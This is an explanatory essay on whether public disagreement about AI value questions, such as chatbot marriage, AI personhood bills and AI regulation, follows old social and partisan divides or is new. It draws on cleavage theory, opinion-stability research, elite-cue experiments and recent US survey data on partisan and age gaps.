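# Do disputes over AI behavior follow existing social divides, or are they new?

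## What would show that an AI question is new?

People disagree about artificial intelligence (AI) value questions, which are about how an AI system ought to behave or be treated. Testing what the system can do cannot answer these questions. Some concern companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Others concern refusal, when an AI model declines to do what a user asks, or moral status, the standing of a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake.

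Anyone seeking the public's view on such questions has to decide whom to ask. If churchgoers, union members or older people already hold a recognizable position on companion chatbots, whoever is asking can find it in surveys or ask the organizations that represent them. If they have no position yet, somebody has to work one out, and who takes part matters more.

### One case, read two ways

In 2025 a woman in California called Kevin Breen, who conducts themed weddings at a Las Vegas chapel, because she wanted to marry a chatbot. According to *Casamento com inteligência artificial entra na mira de parlamentares republicanos nos EUA*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco that drew on reporting by Wired, the ceremony has not taken place and American law would not recognize the marriage. Her request raises the question of whether a chatbot may be an adult's romantic partner.

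Whether a romance with an AI companion counts as cheating may well be a question nobody has had to answer before. Couples broadly agree on what physical infidelity is, but Cyprus Mail's *When the other person isn't real* (2026) describes a survey of 1,709 American adults who did not agree about AI. If a partner had such a romance, 50.5% would call it cheating, 21.2% would not but would feel uncomfortable, and 28.3% would not count it as cheating because an AI is not a real person. Among people who had used AI companion apps, 80.6% said it could be cheating, compared with 44.0% of those who never had. A site that reviews AI-girlfriend apps commissioned the survey, and the sample did not match the country by region or income, so the figures are illustrative and not national estimates. Still, the widest reported gap was between users and non-users, and no church or party has a history of speaking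 for either group.

Without the software, though, the argument looks familiar. After the French Revolution, control over marriage and divorce set churches against the state in Europe. In *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, the political sociologists Lipset and Rokkan (1967) describe the underlying issue as one "of morals, of the control of community norms". Someone who believes that marriage joins two persons before God already has a position on chatbot partners. So does someone who thinks that what adults do on their own phones is private, or that adults may choose partners whom others find ridiculous.

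Since 2022, American state legislators have introduced 23 bills to limit the legal rights of AI systems, and the four states that had passed such laws by Wired's count (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) all have Republican governments. In Oklahoma, the Republican representative Cody Maynard mentioned people trying to marry AI companions when he explained his bill, and said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). But Maynard also wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto their machines, and in Kentucky a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, is proposing much the same law out of the same concern about liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The same kind of bill can therefore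 be part of a dispute about marriage or about corporate responsibility.

### The two views

On one view, social groups have no settled positions on AI value questions, because positions take time and work to form. A Baptist or a trade unionist can inherit a view on divorce or strikes from parents, pastors and organizers, but hardly a view on what a chatbot may say to a lonely adult. Groups could still divide over AI along lines that older organizations never drew, as they have over earlier technology. *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages* (Hooghe and Marks 2024) traces the present political gap between graduates and non-graduates to an information revolution that began in the 1960s and changed who prospered at work.

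The rival view is that AI value questions fall along old divides over privacy, labor, religion and free speech. People usually recognize something in a new question on which they already have a side, and they answer accordingly. *Cleavage Theory* (Marks et al., 2021) argues that conflicts over values usually rest on social divides that last because they grew out of changes in how people live and earn. Very little information can be enough to connect a new choice to an old loyalty. In the 1960 American presidential election, the single fact that the Democratic candidate was Catholic reached nearly everyone and affected the votes of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics.

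The two views differ on whether people answer AI questions based on commitments they already held. This is an empirical question, and we can use three bodies of political science research to decide what evidence to look for.

### What a social cleavage is

A social cleavage is a lasting division between social groups, such as class or religion, that members recognize and that parties or other organizations represent. Lipset and Rokkan identify four in Western Europe. Nation-building set the central culture against ethnic, linguistic and religious minorities in the provinces, and the state against the church. Industrialization set landowners against manufacturers, and employers against workers. They stress that only a few of a society's conflicts ever come to organize politics. Even a real conflict of interest may not shape the party system. Farmers and city people disagreed about food prices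 in France, Italy and Spain as well as in Scandinavia, but distinct farmers' parties became a feature of politics only in the Nordic countries, where cultural resentment had intensified the economic conflict.

Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair (1990) identified three elements of a cleavage that later scholars still use. The first is a basis in social position, such as being a manual worker. The second is a shared identity, which they call "a set of values and beliefs which provides a sense of identity". The third is organizations, such as unions or churches, that carry on the conflict. Bartolini (2011), in *Cleavages, social and political*, adds that the close tie between position, belief and behavior makes cleavages last.

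Scholars dispute how many of these elements a conflict needs. Bartolini uses the word "cleavage" only for conflicts that have all of them. In his terms, people who share interests and an outlook but lack an organization form only a "social divide", and an outlook with an organization but no base in social position makes a "political divide" (Kriesi 2010, *Restructuration of Partisan Politics and the Emergence of a New Cleavage*). He also thinks it matters how hard a group is to leave. A young man who cannot get a job because his name is Iovanovic cannot escape the problem on his own, so he has reason to act with others in the same position. By that standard, users of companion apps are a poor candidate for a cleavage, since they can delete the app. Kriesi is less strict, and suggests that shared values may now define political groups as firmly as occupation once did.

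Hooghe and Marks loosen the definition differently. They point out that its elements can vary independently, and they keep only the core, a durable link between a social group and a party, which has the advantage of being measurable. Their index is the group's share of a party's voters minus its share of all voters. Suppose workers are 60% of voters, 40% of workers vote socialist, and the socialists win 30% of the total vote. Workers then make up 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3, or 80%, of socialist voters, and the index is 80 − 60 = 20 points. The same subtraction works for a side in a dispute. If weekly churchgoers were a quarter of adults but half of those who would ban chatbot marriage, the index would be 25 points, and support for the ban would have a religious base whether or not any party had taken up the issue.

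### When people have no firm answer

A measure like this assumes that survey respondents hold the opinions they give. The political scientist Philip Converse showed in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that they often do not. He used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. He estimated 90% for members of Congress, though he inferred that from their voting records rather than from interviews.

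If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers in the second of the three interviews would have predicted the third better than their answers in the first did. Both predicted it equally well, so Converse concluded that the public must consist mostly of two groups, a hard core whose opinion never changes and a remainder who answer more or less at random. If a share *s* of the public belongs to the hard core and everyone else tosses a coin, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of the public will take the same side twice. Setting that equal to thirteen in twenty gives *s* = 0.3, so by this simple estimate about three people in ten had a real opinion.

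The two-part model fitted best on the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, perhaps the most classic ideological dispute of the day. Politicians had fought over it for years, but fewer than 20% of the electorate had a stable view of it. Opinions were more stable on questions that touched a visible group of people, especially school desegregation, and party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on policy.

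Converse checked whether bad wording explained the unstable answers by looking at people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much steadier, close to the level of party loyalty, which suggests that the wording was good enough for anyone who had thought about the matter. His numbers describe Americans of the 1950s and need not hold for AI, but the method carries over well with one correction. Ten in twenty is the right chance level only when opinion splits evenly. If a share *p* of people say yes, random answers with that split will match across two interviews *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the time. At 90% support that is 82%, so answers to a lopsided question can look stable even when nobody has thought about it.

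### When interests are uncrystallized

Converse calls the opinion of his hard core "well crystallized". The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, uses a similar word differently. She calls citizens' interests on a set of issues uncrystallized when the issues are new to politics, candidates have not taken public positions on them, and parties have not organized around them. All three conditions concern the state of politics rather than what individual citizens think.

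Her examples show the difference. After the fall of communism, hundreds of new parties in Central and Eastern Europe were still working out where they stood, and one in Poland called itself simply Party X. In the United States of the 1990s, sexual harassment was a prominent issue and many women presumably had firm views about it, but the two main parties had not taken opposing positions and candidates seldom mentioned it. Women in the legislatures usually raised such subjects. In Illinois, a bipartisan commission that included the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly proposed the bill that made marital rape a crime. Mansbridge argues that uncrystallized interests are one of the situations in which a group most needs its own members in the deliberating body.

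### Three tests

Put together, this work yields three tests for any AI value question.

The firmness test, which comes from Converse, is whether people give the same answer when asked again months later or in different words. A single survey is not enough to apply it. The half of respondents who called an AI romance cheating might have answered differently at another time.

The group test is whether a person's religion, class, party, education or age predicts their answer. The direction of the gap between groups matters as much as its size. If AI questions follow old divides, groups should differ in the same direction as they do on the older, related dispute, so the people strictest about divorce should also be the strictest about chatbot partners. A large gap along some other line, such as use of the apps, would count against that view, but it would not show that opinion has no pattern.

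The organization test is whether parties, churches, unions or campaign groups have taken opposing sides. It draws on Bartolini and Mair's organizational element and two of Mansbridge's marks. Taking a position is not enough, because the positions must differ, and those of the Oklahoma Republican and the Kentucky Democrat are nearly the same. Mansbridge's remaining mark, time on the agenda, is measured by dates and mostly helps to explain the other results.

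A question can pass one of these tests and fail another. The table gives a case outside AI for each of the main combinations.

| State of the question | Firm answers? | Predictable group differences? | Organizations on opposing sides? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social cleavage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Church or state control of schools in nineteenth-century Europe |
| Quarrel among elites | Only in a small core | At most within that core | Yes | Government or private provision of housing and power, United States, 1950s |
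| Group concern without party sides | Probably, among those affected | Yes, in who raises it | No | Sexual harassment, United States, 1990s |
| Consensus | Yes | No | No | Whether physical infidelity is cheating |
| Unsettled | Probably few | Hard to predict | Not yet | Many issues in Poland just after communism |

Only the private-enterprise row rests on repeated interviews. The other entries on firmness are inferences from how people and parties behaved.

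Consensus and unsettled opinion are the easiest pair to confuse, because both leave small gaps between groups. Suppose that 95% of churchgoers and 95% of the non-religious agree that a chatbot should not pose as a doctor, and that they say so again a year later. The groups share a settled position. Now suppose that 50% of each group would allow chatbot partners. People might be answering at random, or the issue might be cross-cutting, meaning that it divides people within groups more than between them, with convinced supporters and opponents in each group. Comparing the groups gives the same result in both cases, and only a second interview can distinguish them. About half of those answering at random would give the same answer again, compared with nearly all of the convinced. The difference between consensus and unsettled opinion matters for a panel because almost any member can report the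 group's view when there is consensus, but no member can when opinion is unsettled, since the group has no view.

Researchers also have to run the tests separately for each group, because the results can differ from one group to the next. Converse found that the people with stable opinions on one issue formed a small public of their own. A congregation whose clergy have long taught about marriage may have a firm answer on chatbot spouses while its neighbors are still unsure, and a national average would hide the difference.

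## How does a new issue come to divide existing groups?

An issue that doesn't divide social groups in one decade can divide them in the next. Most explanations start with political leaders, who take opposing sides and are followed by the public. People can also divide without any leader, because they judge the same facts by different values. The two processes produce different patterns in surveys, which help show whether an AI value question is really new.

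### When leaders move first

Edward Carmines and James Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989) uses race in the United States to explain how leaders can divide the public. Party leaders took strategic positions on racial issues after 1964, and voters followed them. Political scientists call this sorting, meaning that opinions on an issue come to line up with party or another group identity.

Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, accepts that race was the issue but doubts that party leaders were the main source of the change. He and Alan Abramowitz argued in 1998 that it came from voters at least as much. As leaders drew apart from the 1970s to the 1990s, voters who already held consistent views moved to the party that matched them. On this account, leaders made the choice between parties clearer without changing anyone's mind.

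People may adopt their party's position on an issue or move to the party that shares their own, and both lead to the same survey result. Suppose two parties have 100 supporters each, and in each party 50 people would allow chatbot partners and 50 would not. If fifteen people in each party change their minds to agree with their leaders, one party ends up 65 to 35 in favor and the other 65 to 35 against. If fifteen people in each party instead keep their opinions and switch to the party that agrees with them, the numbers are the same. Only interviews with the same people before and after can show which happened. The difference matters when choosing a panel, because the people who switched parties had a firm opinion to contribute and the people who changed their minds probably did not.

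When a person's opinion on an issue conflicts with their party loyalty, the weaker of the two will probably give way. Party loyalty is usually steadier, as Converse found, so on most issues people probably change their opinion to fit their party. Race may be unusual in that people cared enough about it to leave their party. Few people seem likely to do the same over a chatbot's behavior.

### Why leaders take opposing sides

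In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied why leaders first move apart on a new issue, using American state legislatures. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed their survey. They also examined the hearings, speeches and votes behind four AI measures that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

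Democrats and Republicans agreed about AI in general terms. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating it immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties began to disagree over particular bills. Jacobson and her co-authors identify four triggers for this: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls under.

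Idaho's 2019 debate over pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whom to release before trial, shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. Supporters of a bill on the software first argued that it could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. One legislator denied that the software considered race or nationality. A representative of the state's defense lawyers called the danger theoretical and said the existing bail system was the real injustice. The Republican sponsor then shifted his argument to transparency, since outsiders could not see how the software weighed its factors. The bill had barely survived its committee, but it passed unanimously once the legislature dropped the requirement about bias.

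In Illinois, the choice of policy tool affected whether the parties divided over AI in hiring. In 2019 the state required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews. The bill left committee without debate or witnesses and passed with support from both parties. Two years later, legislators proposed that companies relying only on AI to choose whom to interview in person should report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against the proposal, although it included no penalties and one Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water". Some opponents called the reporting a burden on small businesses. In the survey, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight.

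Colorado passed two AI measures in consecutive years, and different kinds of witnesses testified on each. The 2021 bill required insurers to test their AI-based pricing for discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The 2022 bill paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. All six academics who testified supported it, and only two witnesses, both from the industry, opposed it. Some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

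The facial recognition bill also shows why it matters which policy area an issue falls under. A bill on police software alone might well have split the parties, since 51% of the Democratic legislators in the survey, but only 18% of the Republicans, thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. This bill also covered schools, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime. Similarly, in Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, which made the bill part of a wider question about government software. Jacobson and her co-authors call this tactic "subsystem shopping", meaning that politicians look for the policy area where their proposal will meet the least resistance.

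This evidence is limited. Only about 2% of the legislators responded, and 65% of those who did were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Studying only enacted laws leaves out any bill that partisan conflict blocked. The two Colorado bills also differed in their subject, their witnesses and the kind of organization they regulated, so it is unclear which difference won over the Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues add that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", with Democrats accepting them as a first step and Republicans as a way to avoid anything stronger. Party does matter beyond these three states, however. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the researcher Chinnu Parinandi finds that party alignments influence which states adopt AI laws that protect consumers and which adopt laws that promote economic development.

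These cases partly support both sides of the dispute over whether AI questions are new. The divides in Illinois and Colorado were old disputes over racial discrimination and the regulation of business, but whether they opened at all depended on a few politicians, witnesses and drafting decisions. The Oklahoma and Kentucky bills on AI legal rights could split the parties in the same way if the debate moved from liability to marriage.

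### Do voters take the cue?

After leaders take sides, voters can learn which side is theirs from elite cues, which are signals from politicians, parties or other leaders showing where they stand. A voter who knows almost nothing about an AI bill can quickly form an opinion if she knows that her party's leader opposes it.

Several experiments show that people take cues from their party's leaders. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* describes work by Barber and Pope (2019), who showed people a policy position from the president and found that his party's supporters moved toward it, whether the position was liberal or conservative. The effect was stronger for Donald Trump, but Democrats also moved toward Barack Obama's positions. People consulting only their own values would not have moved in both directions.

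A party leader's cue can shift people's initial opinions without making them less open to arguments. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports a large experiment with 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position, and the arguments persuaded them just as well. This is encouraging for anyone running a deliberative panel.

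Evidence about cues on AI itself is less direct. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans hold a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message warning that the chatbot was biased against their party, which cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Party loyalty can evidently affect how people respond to a chatbot after one short message. But the experiment measured whether people trusted ChatGPT on economics, not whether they would adopt their party's position on what chatbots should be allowed to do.

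Surveys cannot isolate the effect of cues from party leaders. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that supporters of the Green Party in Germany and the Democrats in the United States were more likely than other voters to favor all four kinds of AI moderation in the survey. The researchers interpret this as the influence of party leaders, because the pattern matches what those leaders say. But the pattern would be the same if voters and leaders had reached the same view separately, based on shared values.

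The Institute for Family Studies, an American research organization, tested statements about AI from five prominent people as part of a survey of almost 6,200 Americans (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Among voters nationally, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Support was lower for the statements of three people who favor rapid development: 38% for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, 35% for David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and 32% for the investor Marc Andreessen. The institute has a stake in the subject. It has publicly warned against federal preemption, which would stop states from regulating AI themselves, and one of the test's two authors directs its Family First Technology Initiative.

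Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names so that reputations would not bias the answers. That was sensible for comparing messages, but it means the test cannot measure the effect of elite cues, such as whether Catholics would follow the Pope or Republicans the senator. The statements also differed greatly in strength, which may partly explain the ranking. It is easier to agree that engineers should have a conscience than to accept Andreessen's claim that AI is possibly the best thing our civilization has created.

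Their second experiment did involve parties. Each respondent considered one candidate, randomly described as Republican or Democratic, who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Trump voters and Harris voters both said they would be more likely to support a candidate who backed liability. Republican voters were split over limiting state regulation. Those in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024 turned against Republican candidates who supported it, while those in the states where he did worst favored such candidates. People's stated voting intentions are weak evidence of how they will vote, as the researchers acknowledge. The split among Republicans is more informative than the agreement on liability, because few voters would object to protecting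 children, but voters who were simply following their party should have responded similarly everywhere.

One explanation is that Republican leaders have not given voters a single position to follow. All but one Republican senator joined the Democrats to oppose a federal ban on state AI regulation, and when the proposal came back the party divided openly over it, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Democrats also disagree among themselves. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new data centers while a progressive state senator, Kristen Gonzalez, pressed for a longer one, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Data centers are a separate issue from how AI should behave, but a party that cannot agree on them is unlikely to send its voters a clear message about chatbots.

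Without a clear signal, the same argument can appeal across ideological lines. In July and August 2026, Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). One argument for safety guardrails appealed to all the groups, though focus groups are too small to show how common that reaction is.

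### Dividing without being told

The best evidence that people can divide on their own comes from an experiment about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2006, about 80% of Americans in the study had heard little or nothing about it, yet around 90% immediately gave an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2009).

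When Braman, Kahan and colleagues ran their experiment on nanotechnology, many researchers expected public support for it to grow as people learned more, because the few who already knew about it mostly liked it. Braman, Kahan and colleagues expected new information to divide people according to their values instead, and they tested the two predictions against each other. They reported the experiment in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) and in a scientific journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

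The study measured people's values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist (favoring markets and private choice) to communitarian (favoring the interests of the group). About 1,500 people then read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others read the same definition and two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits such as better medical treatment and cheaper energy, and one on possible harms such as toxic particles and invisible surveillance devices. Everyone rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant that the benefits outweighed the risks.

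| Group | Average with the definition only | Average with balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The overall average barely moved because people with opposite values moved in opposite directions. Among people who did not read the extra paragraphs, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favorable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists, by 0.08 points. Among people who did, egalitarian communitarians were less favorable by 0.24 points. Liberals were also more favorable than conservatives without the paragraphs and less favorable with them. The gap between Republicans and Democrats started at zero, and its growth was not statistically significant.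 Values seem to have divided people where party had not yet done so, which makes sense because no party had said anything about nanotechnology.

The researchers also explained why people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. Those people were less worried about almost everything, including mad cow disease, nuclear power and gay marriage, and reading about nanotechnology would not explain their acceptance of gay marriage. Individualists were more likely to have taken an interest in nanotechnology and less likely to worry about technology in general.

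These effects are small. The two opposed groups moved apart by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they count only changes in the predicted direction, yet the divergence between hierarchical and egalitarian people as a whole was significant only at the 10% level. Only about 350 people read the paragraphs, so there cannot have been many in each cultural type. The study also compared different people, so it shows that informed groups differed more than uninformed ones, but it did not track whether individuals changed their minds. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (2008), a second experiment by the same team, found that people also divided when they read opposing arguments without named authors, though a replication by a skeptical outside team would be stronger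 support.

If the finding holds, a survey that shows little difference between cultural groups on a question nobody has yet considered is weak evidence that they will continue to agree. Before the groups received information, they had no considered opinion and barely differed, but their values already made it possible to predict which way they would lean. A panel that hears balanced evidence could reveal a division that a poll taken beforehand would miss.

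The prediction is harder to make for AI value questions. In the researchers' theory, individualists play down the risks of a technology because taking them seriously would justify restraining markets, and hierarchical people play them down because warnings about risk challenge those in authority. A companion chatbot is a commercial product, so an individualist might want to leave it alone. But some users treat it as a substitute for a husband or wife, which might alarm someone who values traditional authority. A hierarchical individualist could be pulled both ways, and it is unclear from the theory which value would matter more.

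Some evidence suggests that beliefs about AI have already begun to line up with politics. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would win and lose from AI. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, the answers fell into four patterns of belief that predicted which policies people wanted and tended to match their politics. Politicians looking for an issue could build on these patterns. Because the survey was conducted at one point in time, it cannot show whether the beliefs came before or after signals from leaders.

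### What each view predicts

If groups have no settled positions on AI, divisions between them should appear late and depend on leaders, but if AI questions fall along old divides, the divisions should appear as soon as people understand the question.

| | Groups have no settled position | The question falls along an old divide |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gaps stay small or irregular until leaders or organizations take opposing sides | Gaps appear once people learn about the question, even if no leader has spoken |
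| Direction | Depends on who takes which side first and how they frame the issue, so it can vary by place or reverse | Matches the older dispute wherever that dispute is alive |
| Stability | Answers change between interviews, with the wording, or when a leader changes position | Answers hold about as well as opinions on the older dispute |

A survey that finds no gap between groups does little to show whether existing values or leaders divide people on a new issue. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, which fits both explanations, since people may not have learned enough to divide. The most useful evidence comes from the period after people have learned about an issue and before leaders have taken sides. If groups have already split by then, their existing values are probably the cause, whereas a split that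 appears only afterwards more likely comes from leaders.

The direction of a gap between groups is a good test only if researchers name the older dispute before they see the data, because AI touches so many old arguments that nearly any gap will resemble at least one of them. Researchers who expect companion chatbots to divide people as divorce does, for example, should say so in advance and count a gap in the opposite direction as a failed prediction.

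The timing of one recent change suggests that political leaders drove it. Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had become more favorable and Democrats had almost nothing good to say about them, according to a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). In between, a Republican administration that champions the industry took office. The shift would also be expected if Democrats were judging the companies by their political allies, in which case the poll is weak evidence of how Democrats think a chatbot should behave.

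## Do views on AI, jobs and privacy follow older political divides?

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did, but now they worry less. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, counting independents who lean toward a party as its supporters.

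| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | +13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | −7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between the parties barely changed. After 2023, the national figure hardly moved, but the gap shifted by 20 points, 16 of them after the 2024 survey.

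The change came mostly from the ideological ends of the parties. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It did not change significantly among more moderate people in either party.

The reversal in which party worries more about AI weakens the claim that opinions about AI follow a fixed divide. If the worry came from the old dispute over how far government should control business, Democrats should have been the more worried party in 2021. If it came from conservative unease about rapid changes in how people live, Republicans should still be more worried. No single older dispute between the parties fits both the first and last results in the series. We would expect such a reversal if the parties' supporters had no settled position on AI.

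### Did "AI" come to mean something else?

A defender of the old-divide view could answer that people were judging different things in 2021 and 2026. "AI" might have suggested face recognition or self-driving cars at the start of the series and chatbots or lost jobs at the end. People could have kept the same values and applied them to something different.

The timing does not fit this explanation well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and probably did more than any other product to change what the public understood by AI. Concern jumped in the next survey, but by the same amount in both parties. The party that had been more concerned became the less concerned one only later, when chatbots were already familiar.

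Pew also asked whether AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected fewer jobs. In 2026, the Republican share was almost the same, at 68%, but the Democratic share had risen to 75%, even though supporters of both parties had seen the same new products in those two years.

The answer is more convincing if the new meaning of "AI" was political, and people came to judge the technology, like the companies that make it, by its ties to a Republican administration. But in that case, the behavior of politicians and executives caused the change, as the rival view predicts.

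The nanotechnology experiment offers a stronger defense of the old-divide view. In that experiment, liberals were the less favorable side only among people who had read more than a definition. Democrats in 2021 may likewise have known little about AI and become suspicious as they learned more. Pew's series cannot rule this out, since people may have learned about AI's effects on work and energy use only after 2024. But the public probably learned the most about AI in 2023, and the parties did not divide any further then.

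Surveys can hold the meaning of "AI" constant by defining it for everyone. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues gave 2,519 Americans the same description, with examples from self-driving cars to military programs, before asking their opinion (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Among those surveyed, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. The parties' views were also similar in Pew's survey that year, so the description seems to have made little difference.

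Eom and colleagues say that AI "continues to be a relatively nonpartisan issue". They compare their results with a survey they published in 2022, when Pew's question produced a 14-point gap between the parties. If the earlier survey found the parties close together, the size of the gap depended on whether the question was about concern or risk, so the partisan divide was not deep.

### Are these opinions firm?

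Interviewing the same people again can show whether their opinions reverse, which might mean those opinions were never firm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of American adults, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. The center interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys.

One question was whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.64, where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicts the second exactly. In Converse's two-part model, this correlation equals the share of people with a fixed opinion, because everyone else's answers are unrelated from one interview to the next. By that measure, nearly two-thirds of these respondents had a fixed opinion about AI's impact, compared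 with about 30% on Converse's typical question.

That estimate is probably too high. Annenberg's calculation leaves out 152 of the 1,241 people, apparently because they had no definite answer in one of the interviews, and if none of them had a fixed opinion the share falls to about 56%. The two interviews were also only about four months apart, compared with two years in Converse's study. Still, answers about AI's impact on the country were nearly as steady as people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month, which had a correlation of 0.66 between the interviews.

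Most Americans seem to have a view on whether AI will be good or bad for the country. But that view is a forecast, and someone can be sure that AI will do harm without having thought about what a chatbot should do. The surveys on concern, jobs and privacy all have this limit, so they are at best indirect evidence about what values people want AI to have.

### Where the parties agree and where they split

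Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, the Associated Press and the research center NORC asked Americans what the government's priorities on AI should be. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most Democrats and most Republicans rated both goals that important.

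Among other priorities, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China, and less likely to stress limiting environmental harm. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

Few people would reject the goals that the parties shared, so those goals were easy to agree on. A Democrat and a Republican who both want human control of AI may disagree about who should exercise it. The splits are more informative because they follow arguments that the parties were already having about growth, trade and the environment.

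Annenberg's figures show the same thing in more detail. The center asked what impact AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The table covers nine of these areas and gives the percentage of respondents who expected a negative impact on each, by party and age.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58 | 37 | 21 | 67 | 35 | 32 |
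| Jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| The economy | 45 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 29 | 16 |
| Education | 46 | 33 | 13 | 51 | 29 | 22 |
| Accuracy of news | 57 | 45 | 12 | 63 | 43 | 20 |
| Privacy | 74 | 65 | 9 | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| Mental health | 52 | 46 | 6 | 53 | 41 | 12 |
| Medical research | 17 | 13 | 4 | 25 | 9 | 16 |

(The figures on the economy, mental health and medical research come from the February–March survey and the others from June–July. With samples of this size, a party gap of less than about 7 points could easily be chance.)

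The party gap is widest on AI's effects on the environment and jobs, which Democrats and Republicans have fought over for decades. It is narrowest on medical research and mental health. Older political divides therefore explain views on particular consequences of AI better than views on AI in general. People seem to apply their existing partisan opinions about the environment to AI when a question links the two.

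The age gap is wider than the party gap in seven of the nine areas. Younger Americans also tend to lean Democratic, and the published figures do not separate the two effects. But party alone can hardly explain the 32-point age gap on the environment, where the parties are 21 points apart. Eom and colleagues also found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI very or extremely risky, compared with 44% of those 65 and over.

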